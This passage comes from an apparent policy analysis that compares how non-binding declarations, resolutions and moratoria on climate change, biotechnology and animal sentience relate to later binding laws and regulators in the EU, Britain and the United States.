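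The European Parliament declared its own climate and environment emergency on November 28, 2019, by 429 votes to 225. The European Climate Law followed in 2021. It made net zero by 2050 a legal obligation for the EU, set a target of cutting net emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and created a scientific advisory board. But Ursula von der Leyen had promised a climate law with the same 2050 goal in July 2019, more than four months before the declaration, while asking the Parliament to approve her as president of the European Commission. The Commission proposed the law in March 2020.

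The 55 percent target is slightly better evidence that the declaration was a precursor to legislation. Von der Leyen originally promised a cut of at least 50 percent, rising towards 55 if possible. On the day of the declaration, the Parliament passed a separate resolution asking for 55, but it had already made the same request in March 2019, so the declaration added no new demand. In 2020 the Parliament raised its demand to 60 percent, but national governments kept the target at 55.

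The Parliament had stronger ways to influence the law than declaring an emergency. Von der Leyen needed a majority in July 2019 and won it by only nine votes, which gave members who cared about climate change a good opportunity to ask for commitments. The law later needed the Parliament's approval to pass. Both 2019 declarations look largely like by-products, since the policy was already being prepared and the same public concern had encouraged both the declaration and the law. They may have strengthened some politicians' resolve, but neither explains any major provision beyond those the earlier plans already explain.

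### Two resolutions in the US Senate

American senators have used the same kind of non-binding text both to oppose and to support binding limits on emissions, and the text opposing them had the clearer effect.

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto climate negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. In the Byrd-Hagel resolution, senators accepted that climate change needed a global response, and on that ground objected to the planned treaty because it would exempt developing countries from new limits. They declared that the United States should not sign such a treaty unless developing countries also took on commitments in the same period, and should not sign any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

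The resolution was not binding, and the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998. But the US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and 95 senators had just set conditions for their approval that the protocol did not meet. President Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

This is a good example of Gersen and Posner's argument that resolutions work by informing people about future law. The senators' opinion mattered because they could enforce it later by voting no. It is less clear that the resolution changed the outcome, since the senators already objected to the treaty and it would probably have fallen short of two thirds anyway. The resolution mainly let the President and other governments learn of the defeat in advance. It also shows why anyone counting acknowledgments needs to read past the preamble, since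 a text can recognise a problem and still be meant to prevent the most likely law about it.

In June 2005 the Senate adopted a sense-of-the-Senate resolution with the opposite purpose. Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat from New Mexico, led the resolution, which called on Congress to enact mandatory, market-based limits on greenhouse gases that would slow, stop and reverse the growth of emissions. The limits were meant to avoid significant harm to the economy and encourage America's trading partners to act as well. More than fifty senators voted against an attempt to kill the resolution.

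On the same day, the Senate voted 60 to 38 against a proposal by John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, for a mandatory cap on emissions with permits that companies could trade. At least a dozen senators therefore supported mandatory limits in principle but did not vote for the only ones proposed. The conditions about the economy and trading partners gave them a way to explain both positions, much as Mayhew would have predicted for a vaguely worded commitment.

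Later attempts to pass a law also failed. In June 2008, supporters of a cap-and-trade bill sponsored by Lieberman and John Warner won 48 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate in the Senate. The House passed a different bill, Waxman-Markey, by 219 to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 on finding 60 votes for a companion bill. Federal limits on greenhouse gases came instead under the Clean Air Act of 1970, after the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the act covered those gases. Successive administrations have repeatedly rewritten those rules.

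The votes on June 22, 2005, look like substitution, because senators could show concern with one vote and avoid imposing a duty on industry with the other. The resolution may have cost the cap some support, but the evidence is slight. McCain and Lieberman had won 43 votes for a similar cap in 2003, five more than in 2005, but their 2005 version added subsidies for nuclear power, which put off some supporters. The 48 votes in 2008 show that the resolution did not cause a lasting loss of support, although the Democrats had gained Senate seats in between. The resolution more clearly failed to commit enough senators to pass a cap, even with a bill ready and a sympathetic President in office from 2009.

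### Popular bills that governments shelved

Friends of the Earth's attempts to repeat its British success in other countries give some idea of how far that success depended on British conditions. Groups in seven European countries began campaigns in 2008, and the Foreign Office helped organise seminars at which British officials and campaigners explained the Climate Change Act. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups and the parliament's environment committee supported a draft climate law. Carter and Childs report that the fossil fuel lobby strongly opposed it and the socialist government withdrew it just before the April 2010 election. The right-wing Fidesz party won, and the draft went no further.

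Hungary did adopt a climate law with a 2050 target in 2020, under Fidesz. By then EU leaders had agreed on net zero for the whole union, which is a more plausible cause than a draft from ten years earlier. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden passed laws of varying strength between 2011 and 2017, but Carter and Childs do not attribute them to the campaigns. The financial crisis had pushed climate change down the agenda, and the other groups were smaller. In countries where voters choose between party lists, it was also hard to pressure individual members of parliament.

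Britain's Climate and Nature Bill failed, although these methods had worked in Britain before. The campaign group Zero Hour had promoted versions of the bill since about 2020. According to UK Parliament's *Climate and Nature Bill*, the version before the Commons in 2025 would have required the country to meet climate and nature targets, made a minister carry out a strategy for meeting them, and set up a citizens' assembly to advise on the strategy. Its sponsor, the Liberal Democrat Roz Savage, also wanted Britain to count the emissions and damage to nature that its imports cause abroad. Zero Hour's *So, what's next for the CAN Bill campaign?* lists 191 MPs as supporters.

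The second reading debate took place on January 24, 2025. In Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025), one MP asked Savage whether ministers meant to kick the bill "into the long grass" because they neither supported it nor wanted to be seen opposing it. Savage disagreed and described fruitful talks with the government. Beyond the Vote's *Motion to adjourn debate* (2025) records that MPs adjourned the debate later that day by 120 votes to 7, with the government's support. At most seven of the 191 supporters therefore voted to continue the debate.

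Despite that figure, the others may still have been sincere. Zero Hour's *CAN Bill* explains that Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, had promised Savage to work on the bill's aims, "including for legislation", and that the debate was due to resume on July 11. MPs who trusted the promise had a reason to accept a delay. The government had also applied pressure. Zero Hour's *Climate and Nature Bill* describes a three-line whip, the strictest instruction a party gives its MPs, but Warren's post for the same campaign, *Government tries to bury the Bill… But we’re bringing it back*, reports only a threat of one.

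The bill never became law. The campaign's list of gains includes an annual statement to Parliament on climate and nature, a joint report by two ministries, an agreement between two advisory bodies, a research centre and a strategy for public participation. None of these imposes the duties in the bill. This is clearer evidence of substitution than the Senate votes, because ministers offered softer commitments while negotiating over a binding text, and the sponsor then accepted a delay. It is doubtful that the bill would have passed otherwise, since the government had a large majority and could have voted it down.

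In a February 2026 debate on a bill to protect wildlife in international waters, Savage later thanked the government for commitments made during talks about her own bill, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Climate and Nature Bill 2023-24 Alert Sample*. The wildlife bill carried out a treaty that Britain had already signed, so her campaign may have brought the legislation forward but did not originate it.

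Campaigners also tried to use the 2019 emergency declaration to revive the bill. UK Parliament's *Climate and Nature Bill* (2025), a motion put down on the declaration's sixth anniversary, cites the declaration and asks for more debating time. It attracted 106 signatures, but the government did not provide the time. In *This week marked 6 years since Parliament declared an environment and climate*, the Zero Hour campaign complained that British policies still resembled "business as usual". Campaigners were citing the declaration to legislators, as the theories of attention and commitment predict, but it gave them no power over a government that preferred not to legislate. By May 2026 they were promoting a different proposal, described in Zero Hour's *What is the Nature + National Security Bill?* (2026).

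Motion 178 and the Climate and Nature Bill both had a detailed proposal, an energetic campaign and supporters in several parties. But only 29 percent of MPs supported the later bill, compared with 64 percent for the motion, and the bill would have added to an existing climate law rather than filled a gap. Most importantly, the leader of the opposition was not trying to go further than the government on climate. Savage noted that Labour had a long history of supporting the bill before it took office. Once in power, it could drop its support without losing environmentally minded voters to the Conservatives, who were moving in the other direction, though it risked losing some to the Greens and Liberal Democrats.

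### The Climate Change Act in late 2026

The Climate Change Act remains in force, and the government still sets budgets under it. On June 2, 2026, ministers proposed a limit of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2038 to 2042, the level the Climate Change Committee had advised. This would cut emissions by about 87 percent from 1990 levels, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026). MPs approved the limit on June 24 by 332 votes to 94, as Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026) reports.

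The cross-party agreement that produced the Act has ended. Conservative and Reform UK MPs opposed the new budget (Holder, *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target*). In 2021 the previous budget was so uncontroversial that a committee dealt with it without a full Commons debate (ECIU, *Analysis*). In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority (Ward, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, 2025). The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie listed a repeal proposal for September 2, 2026 (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). A month later the party's shadow chancellor attacked "harmful" net zero targets (Holder, *Shadow Chancellor vows to axe red tape and taxes*, 2026). Reform UK, which Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) calls a major force in British politics, also campaigns against net zero.

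Early day motions are now a poor guide to how well defended the Act is. After Badenoch's announcement, a motion condemning the plan drew 25 signatures, none from Labour MPs (UK Parliament, 2025). Eight months later, 332 MPs voted for the new carbon budget. Because the Act is binding, a government that dislikes it must still meet the budgets or persuade Parliament to change the law. The Act's opponents will have their next chance to win the majority they need for repeal at the general election due by August 2029.

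## Biotechnology: declarations, guidelines and moratoria

Scientists, rather than a legislature, gave the best-known early warning about genetic engineering. By the early 1970s they could splice DNA from one organism into that of another, producing recombinant DNA. Many experiments used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared they might accidentally create an epidemic disease. In 1974 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research in the United States, to set up a committee that would write guidelines. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that they recommended laboratories match their containment to the risk each experiment might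 pose.

The scientists had asked for guidelines, so the lack of a later statute does not mean that Asilomar failed. In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits went further, writing to President Ford to urge that the rules cover all federal and private research.

### American guidelines and the bills that failed

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. They described four levels of laboratory, the strictest with airlocks and protective clothing. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, though other federal agencies soon applied them to their own research. A scientist who broke the rules could lose funding. Companies using their own money did not have to follow them, although most chose to.

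In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to everyone, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Donald Fredrickson, who was director of NIH at the time. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, and two got through committee, Kennedy's in the Senate and a later one in the House. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee staff memo, describes the House bill as a two-year measure that would have applied the guidelines' safety rules to all laboratories, public and private, and let the government inspect them and impose fines of $5,000. Neither bill reached a floor vote.

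Zimmerman reports that the relevant subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists thought the guidelines were sound and should be enforceable against everyone. Amendments about minor procedures still slowed the 1977 bills, as did a dispute over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Universities lobbied for an override, and environmental groups lobbied against it. One House chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, while Kennedy defended the right of local governments to be stricter.

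During the delay, many scientists decided that no statute was needed. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 delegates to the Gordon Conference, where researchers had first raised the alarm in 1973, signed a letter to Congress in June 1977 opposing Kennedy's bill. Some of those who had called for the 1974 pause now thought they had exaggerated the danger. They argued that more than 250 studies had given no sign of harm, that existing public health law gave the government enough authority, and that a new bureaucracy would hold back research.

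The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes Fredrickson as insisting on guidelines, partly because NIH could revise them more easily than regulations, but he also personally endorsed the House bill, calling it the most promising solution so far. The guidelines did not prove easy to revise. The first version had no procedure for changing it, and NIH needed two and a half years to replace it with a looser one. When the new version came out in December 1978, the government also asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their existing powers over private research. Fredrickson then wrote that Congress need not return to the subject soon. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have required private laboratories to notify the government of their work, also failed.

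Even without a statute, the guidelines created a good deal of regulatory capacity. NIH had an advisory committee and an office with its own staff, and research institutions had local biosafety committees to review experiments. In 1978 the advisory committee gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists. NIH could also penalise researchers. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters describes how it restricted Martin Cline's grants for three years after Cline, a California researcher, tried gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without permission. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent the committee their plans for large-scale production, but the committee could not require them to. Capacity was therefore weakest over private industry, which the failed bills would have covered.

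This looks like the benign form of substitution that Gersen and Posner describe, since laboratories changed their conduct before any law required it. The National Library of Medicine reports that nobody accidentally produced a new epidemic disease in the following three decades. But the guidelines were probably not the only reason Congress lost interest. Scientists had come to see the work as less dangerous, which would have weakened the case for a law even without the NIH guidelines.

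### A binding rule in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed the kind of law that Congress did not. A local newspaper article about Harvard's plans for a special recombinant DNA laboratory had alarmed residents. After two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the two riskiest classes of experiment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a board of residents to examine the subject.

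According to Cambridge Day, the board included a physician, a scholar of urban development and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none of its members had done biological research. They heard both sides and agreed in December that the research should continue under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The council turned their recommendations into an ordinance in February 1977. Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed an amendment to ban the research completely, but it failed (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

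Cambridge City Council's ordinance required institutions to write a safety manual, submit it to a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee and train their laboratory staff. The committee still exists under another name. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) gives it at least five members and authorises the city manager to provide staff.

The Cambridge moratorium is more likely than Asilomar to have been a precursor to binding regulation. The council asked for a pause and a review, and within about seven months it had a binding rule and a body to apply it. Public alarm about Harvard's plans might have produced an ordinance anyway. But the moratorium gave the council time to set up a review board, whose unanimous advice helped settle an issue that had split the council 5 to 4. The moratorium also had two advantages that most acknowledgments lack: the city could pass the law itself,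 and NIH had already written most of the rules. Johnson reports that several other state and local governments regulated the research and that legislators in a number of states introduced bills.

### The European blockade of genetically modified crops

In the European Union, the governments that signed the most effective declaration on biotechnology could stop what they objected to. Since 1990, companies had needed official approval to sell genetically modified (GM) crops. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) explains the procedure. The company applied to one national government. If another government objected and they could not agree, the Commission proposed a decision, and a committee of national representatives voted on it. If the proposal did not get enough votes, it went to national ministers in the Council. If they reached no decision within three months, the Commission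 could approve the crop. The government that had received the application then had to give its written consent.

In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new approvals suspended until the EU adopted rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Seven other governments signed a milder statement, promising a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and no approvals until a product had been shown to be harmless. Both texts appear in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999).

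The fifteen member states had 87 votes, weighted roughly by population, and an approval needed 62. The five governments held 30, so even if every other state had voted for a crop, it would have won only 57.

Those votes could not stop the Commission from approving a crop after a deadlock, as it had done before. Von Homeyer's *The Revision of the Direction on the Deliberate Release* describes a GM maize that only France supported in the Council in 1996. The Commission approved it that December, and Austria, Luxembourg and Italy responded by banning it. France later refused final consent to crops whose applications it had forwarded. By 1999 the Commission had good reason to think another forced approval would lead to more bans. The blockade therefore depended on the governments' votes, their power to withhold consent, and the Commission's reluctance to fight them.

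Some officials suspected hypocrisy, and the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, wrote to governments that backed a moratorium while submitting applications of their own, according to CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*. But the EU approved no new GM product from October 1998 until after the United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel later found that an undeclared moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006).

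Two sets of binding rules followed the declaration, which explains the second better than the first. The first, Directive 2001/18, added monitoring of approved products, stricter risk assessment and a public register. The Commission had begun revising the old law in 1993 to loosen it, but pressure from governments made the result stricter. Ministers agreed on the directive's main points at the same June 1999 meeting that produced the declaration, so the declaration cannot have caused that agreement. The eight months of blocked approvals before the meeting are a more likely cause.

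The regulations of September 2003 met the five governments' demand by requiring labels and records that let officials trace GM products. The governments also kept to their condition. In October 2001, after the new directive had passed, ministers refused the Commission's request to restart approvals, BioWorld reports. Several were still refusing in March 2003 because the remaining rules were not yet law, according to Times Higher Education (2003). Approvals resumed once the rules were in place. The governments had used the declaration to tell the Commission how to end the blockade, much as the Senate used the Byrd-Hagel resolution to tell President Clinton what kind of treaty it would accept.

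The new rules also increased regulators' capacity. The European Food Safety Authority, a central body of scientific experts, replaced national agencies in assessing the risks of GM food, and the tracing records gave regulators information they had lacked.

Wider changes in European politics could explain much of this. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes their divergence largely to changes in how Europeans regulated risk in general. Mad cow disease and other food scares had damaged trust in official assurances in the 1990s, and that distrust probably encouraged both the declaration and the stricter law. The WTO complaint may have hurried the final stage, but the Commission had proposed the labelling and tracing rules in July 2001, nearly two years earlier. Distrust explains why Europeans wanted strict rules better than it explains why approvals restarted only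 after the EU adopted the particular rules that the five governments had named.

The European Parliament has objected to GM crops many times with much less effect. Since 2003 national governments have usually failed to reach a majority for or against a crop, leaving the decision to the Commission. The Parliament can formally object only on the ground that a decision exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then reconsider but may go ahead. Between 2014 and 2019 the Parliament passed 36 resolutions against GM products, mostly imports for food and animal feed, and the Commission kept approving imports. National representatives were still voting on new approvals in October 2025, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026).

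The Parliament had more influence when the EU needed its agreement to pass a law. In 1987 the Parliament adopted a report warning of special risks from genetic engineering, and a proposed five-year ban on selling certain products failed by one vote. The first EU law on releasing GM organisms followed in 1990. Skogstad (2011) notes in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* that if the Parliament had rejected that law, only a unanimous Council could have overruled it. Germany and Denmark also influenced the law, because they had begun to pass their own rules, which threatened to divide the common market.

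### Treaties on human genetics

At the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, symbolic statements may have been a precursor to binding regulation, though the process was slow. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly consists of members of national parliaments and can only make recommendations to governments. In 1982 it asked them to recognise a right to inherit genes that had not been artificially altered, and to draw up a European agreement on genetic engineering in humans. It recommended limits on research with human embryos in 1986 and 1989, and asked for a general treaty on bioethics in 1991.

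That treaty opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997 and took effect in 1999. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention forbids any intervention that aims to change the genes of a person's descendants. Another article bans creating embryos for research, a ban the Assembly had requested in 1986. These provisions resemble the recommendations closely enough to suggest some influence, but the treaty came fifteen years after the first recommendation. During that time in vitro fertilisation spread, national laws diverged, and European justice ministers backed the idea of a treaty in 1990. The Assembly probably helped to put the subject on the agenda and keep it there, while ministers and their expert committee negotiated the text.

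The treaty binds only the roughly thirty countries that ratified it. Britain, which allows scientists to create embryos for research, never signed, and neither did Germany, where critics thought the treaty gave too little protection to patients who cannot consent. The treaty created no inspectorate, countries must provide their own penalties, and the European Court of Human Rights can give only advisory opinions on what the treaty means. The Assembly also asked for a right to an unaltered genetic inheritance to be added to the European Convention on Human Rights, but it never was.

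The United Nations turned to a declaration on human cloning after its members failed to agree on a treaty. France and Germany proposed in 2001 that countries negotiate a ban on reproductive cloning, which creates a cloned baby. Nearly every government opposed such cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research as well, which Britain and Belgium refused to accept. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. A year later the two sides gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration.

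The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", wording that each side could interpret in its own way. Britain announced that it would continue to allow cloning for research. No treaty followed, and the declaration created no body to monitor what countries did.

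Governments agreed to draft the declaration only after the treaty had failed, so it was not a substitute for the treaty. At most, it made it easier for them not to try again. Many countries banned reproductive cloning in their own laws, but the declaration did not cause the bans that came before 2005, such as Britain's in 2001. A 1997 UNESCO declaration had also opposed reproductive cloning without leading to a worldwide treaty. The Council of Europe added a binding ban to the Oviedo Convention through a protocol in 1998, a year after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. Its members already had a treaty to attach the ban to, and the protocol let each country define what counted as a human being, which avoided much of the later dispute at the UN.

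### Germline editing in the United States

The United States restricted heritable gene editing before the Senate considered a resolution about it. In April 2015, Chinese scientists reported that they had edited the genes of human embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, Congress attached a condition, called a rider, to a spending law. The rider prevents the FDA from considering any trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify an embryo to carry an inheritable genetic change.

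The rider works through existing drug law, so it did not need to create a new body. A researcher must apply to the FDA before testing a gene therapy on people, and may normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA may not acknowledge receiving an application covered by the rider and must treat it as if it never arrived, so the 30 days never start. The rider does not ban editing embryos in a privately funded laboratory.

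In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. In July 2019 senators introduced a resolution calling for international ethical standards rather than another American rule, but the Senate never adopted it. The existing American restriction was already three and a half years old, so the resolution could not have led to it. Someone who did not check the dates might assume that the resolution came first, as is usual.

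The rider is weaker than an ordinary statute in that it expires unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of its draft spending bill, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later. The scandal over the twins may have done more than the resolution to keep the rider in place. Congress has also used an annual rider since 1996 to ban federal funding for research that destroys human embryos.

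### The Warnock report

Britain instead used an inquiry to draft rules and propose a regulator, an approach that members of the House of Lords have since suggested as a model for AI. After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, ministers appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report was advice to the government, not an acknowledgment by Parliament. The committee recommended that scientists not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and that clinics and researchers need a licence from a new statutory authority.

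Parliament enacted both proposals in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The new authority began work in 1991 with its own staff, income from fees, and powers to inspect clinics and withdraw licences. Working without a licence became a crime. Two medical bodies had already set up a voluntary licensing system in 1985. It did not become a substitute for legislation, perhaps because the voluntary body had no legal powers and its founders wanted Parliament to act.

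After the report, Parliament could still have banned all embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell that would have done so, but opponents used up the time it needed to pass. Scientists and patients then campaigned for research, and in April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow it on embryos up to 14 days old. The campaign explains much of the change in votes, but the campaigners were defending a limit and a licensing system that Warnock's committee had designed.

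Parliament acted faster on surrogacy, banning commercial agencies in 1985 after newspapers reported that a British woman had been paid to carry a baby for a foreign couple. The committee had also wanted to ban non-profit agencies, but Parliament never did.

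## Animal welfare: recognising sentience and changing the law

European governments agreed to a non-binding statement on animal welfare in 1992, and by the end of 2009 they had turned it into a binding article of the EU's founding treaties. The article recognises animals as sentient, meaning they can have experiences that matter to them, such as pain or pleasure. It imposes a duty on governments and EU institutions, not on farmers, so it could have become binding without changing anything on farms.

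### From a declaration to a treaty article

In 1991 a British campaign group petitioned the European Parliament to recognise animals as sentient, according to Compassion in World Farming's *The Lisbon Treaty recognising animal sentience* (2009). Governments were then negotiating the Maastricht Treaty, and they attached a non-binding declaration on animal welfare. In it they called on European institutions and national governments to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" when making or carrying out European laws on farming, transport, the single market and research, but they did not mention sentience.

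British ministers soon used the declaration to argue for something stronger. In February 1996 the Conservative agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, told MPs that "the time has now come to build on it" (Hansard, 1996). He planned to ask other governments for a protocol, an annex with the same legal force as the treaty, and they agreed to one at Amsterdam in June 1997. Compassion in World Farming's *Our victory in enshrining animal sentience in EU law* (2020) gives much of the credit to a minister named Morley, who persuaded Tony Blair to take up the request six weeks after Blair became prime minister. Hogg's answer shows that Britain had already adopted the policy under the Conservatives, so the change of government explains less than the campaigners' account suggests. His answer is also unusually direct evidence for the precursor hypothesis, because he cited the acknowledgment as the basis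 for a binding text before that text existed.

The governments first used the phrase "sentient beings" in the protocol's preamble, reprinted in the European Union's *Protocol (No 33) on protection and welfare of animals* (2006). They also turned a request into a duty by requiring European institutions and member states to pay full regard to animal welfare in the same four policy areas. In December 2009, the Lisbon Treaty moved the duty into the main text, as Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and extended it to fisheries, technological development and space. The EU must still respect national laws and customs on "religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage", as quoted in DRZE's *Animal protection in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. That exemption covers bullfighting and slaughter without stunning.

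The main European laws on farm animals do not follow the same upward path.

| Year | Law | Strongest recognition in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Stunning before slaughter | None |
| 1986 | Minimum space for caged hens | None |
| 1991 | Minimum standards for calves, pigs and transport | None |
| 1997 (January) | Ban on individual crates for calves over eight weeks old, complete by 2007 | Declaration |
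| 1998 | General standards for all farmed animals | Declaration (protocol agreed) |
| 1999 | Ban on barren battery cages for hens from 2012 | Protocol |
| 2001 | Ban on individual stalls for sows during most of pregnancy from 2013 | Protocol |
| 2007 | Minimum standards for meat chickens | Protocol |
| 2009 (September) | New rules on slaughter | Protocol (Article 13 agreed) |

European governments regulated farming before they acknowledged animal welfare in a treaty. They adopted their strictest rules between 1997 and 2001, which fits the precursor hypothesis. But earlier directives on hens, calves and pigs had required the Commission to review the science by fixed dates, and those reviews led to the later bans. Austria, Finland and Sweden, which had strict welfare laws, had also joined the EU in 1995. Treaty recognition may have helped the bans' supporters, but the binding orders to review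 existing laws probably did more to get new ones onto the agenda.

After Article 13 took effect, more than a decade passed without a new EU law on how farmers may keep their animals. This suggests that recognition alone does not drive regulation, since otherwise those years should have produced the most new laws.

*The Relationship between Humans and Other Animals in European Animal Welfare Legislation* argues that the laws contain many exceptions and are meant to bring people additional benefits rather than to improve animals' lives. That seems too sweeping for the 1999 ban, which made farmers replace the barest cages, though it still allowed larger ones with a perch and a nest. Recognising sentience created no inspectors to enforce such rules. When the ban took effect in 2012, the Commission used powers it already had to begin legal action against thirteen countries that were not ready.

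Some equally clear requests led to no legislative proposal for years. In 2012, a majority of the European Parliament's members signed a declaration calling for an eight-hour limit on journeys to slaughter. The Commission did not propose a comparable limit until December 2023.

### How judges have used the clause

The Amsterdam protocol was first tested during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. A Dutch woman named Jippes, who kept a few sheep and goats, wanted to vaccinate them so that the authorities would not have to kill them. European law banned routine vaccination, and Jippes argued that the ban conflicted with the protocol. The European Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the protocol had not made animal welfare a general principle of European law that could override other legislation. Legislators had to take welfare into account, and the court found that they had done so.

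Article 13 had more influence in a case about religious slaughter. In 2017 the Belgian region of Flanders required slaughterhouses to stun every animal, using a reversible method for ritual slaughter. Jewish and Muslim organisations challenged the rule, and the Court's legal adviser recommended ruling in their favour. The judges upheld the rule in December 2020, interpreting the EU's slaughter regulation in the light of Article 13 and of religious freedom. They gave weight to the growing importance that democratic societies attach to animal welfare. The regulation already allowed stricter national rules, so Flanders might have won without Article 13.

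Lawmakers won both cases. A sentience clause seems to help a legislature defend a law it has passed more than it helps anyone force a reluctant legislature to pass one. The same may be true of clauses that deny sentience, such as those American legislators have written about AI.

### Britain's Animal Sentience Committee

When Britain left the EU, Article 13 stopped applying there. MPs had voted in November 2017 against carrying it over into British law, and ministers promised a replacement after a public outcry. The resulting Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises that all non-human vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapods such as crabs are sentient.

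The Act requires ministers to maintain a committee of experts, which may report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The environment department hosts the committee, and the minister responsible must lay a response before Parliament within three months, according to the UK government (2025). The Act does not require ministers to have such regard. Article 13 did give governments that duty, but it created no body to check whether they fulfilled it.

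The committee has some regulatory capacity because it has members, a host department and a right to an answer. But it has no power under the Act to order policy changes, demand documents or punish anyone. The Animal Sentience Committee lists publications on the Online Safety Act, rented housing, veterinary medicines and the restrictions on XL Bully dogs. Many of these subjects have little to do with farming, which is useful if the aim is to make departments think about animals when they otherwise would not.

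It is harder to find a rule that the committee caused. On glue traps, it concluded that ministers had properly considered animal welfare when the legislation passed (UK government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee views on animals as sentient beings*). In March 2026 it reported on a restriction on lead in ammunition, but the process that led to the restriction began in April 2021, a year before the Act passed (UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report*, 2026). In February 2026 the minister Angela Eagle said that the department "greatly values" the committee's work (Parallel Parliament's *Animal Sentience Committee*, 2026), but a minister would be expected to praise a body that the department hosts.

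Crabs and octopuses offer a better test, because the 2022 Act recognised them as sentient while the main cruelty law, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, protects only vertebrates unless ministers extend it. Committee members Meredith and Hawkins (2026) wrote an opinion on how the law defines animals. The committee sent it to MPs as a letter and noted that it was not a formal report, so ministers did not have to reply. By then, ministers had published an animal welfare strategy for England in which they described boiling crustaceans alive as unacceptable and promised guidance on other methods. The recognition may well have encouraged this, but the promised guidance would not be binding.

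Other British acknowledgments about animals have had mixed results. In 2011 the House of Commons agreed without a vote that ministers should ban wild animals in circuses by July 2012. Parliament did not pass the ban until 2019, when it affected only about twenty animals. In 2014 MPs voted 219 to 1 to stop a badger cull, but the government continued it. The promise of a sentience law produced a statute fairly quickly by comparison, perhaps because ministers could keep the promise without restricting any industry.

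### The European Parliament's vote on cages

A ban on cages for farm animals would restrict a large industry. In June 2021 the European Parliament voted by 558 to 37 to phase out cages, if possible by 2027. The vote supported End the Cage Age, a petition with about 1.4 million signatures. It was a European citizens' initiative, which the Commission must answer if it collects a million signatures across enough countries. Three weeks after the vote, the Commission promised to propose, by the end of 2023, a law to phase out and finally prohibit cages for all the animals in the petition (European Commission's *End the Cage Age*). These included hens, sows and calves, which EU law already covered, and others such as rabbits, ducks and quail.

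The vote was probably less influential than its timing suggests. The Commission had to answer the petition regardless of the vote, and it had already promised to revise its animal welfare laws as part of a wider food strategy, as EUbusiness notes. The large majority may have encouraged it to accept every demand instead of only some.

The Commission then missed the deadline. In December 2023 it proposed new rules on transporting animals and on breeding dogs and cats, but nothing on cages. Food prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, and farming organisations opposed the cost of new animal housing. The campaign's citizens' committee sued the Commission in March 2024. At a hearing in 2026 the Commission's lawyers argued that its timetable was "indicative and not binding", according to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*.

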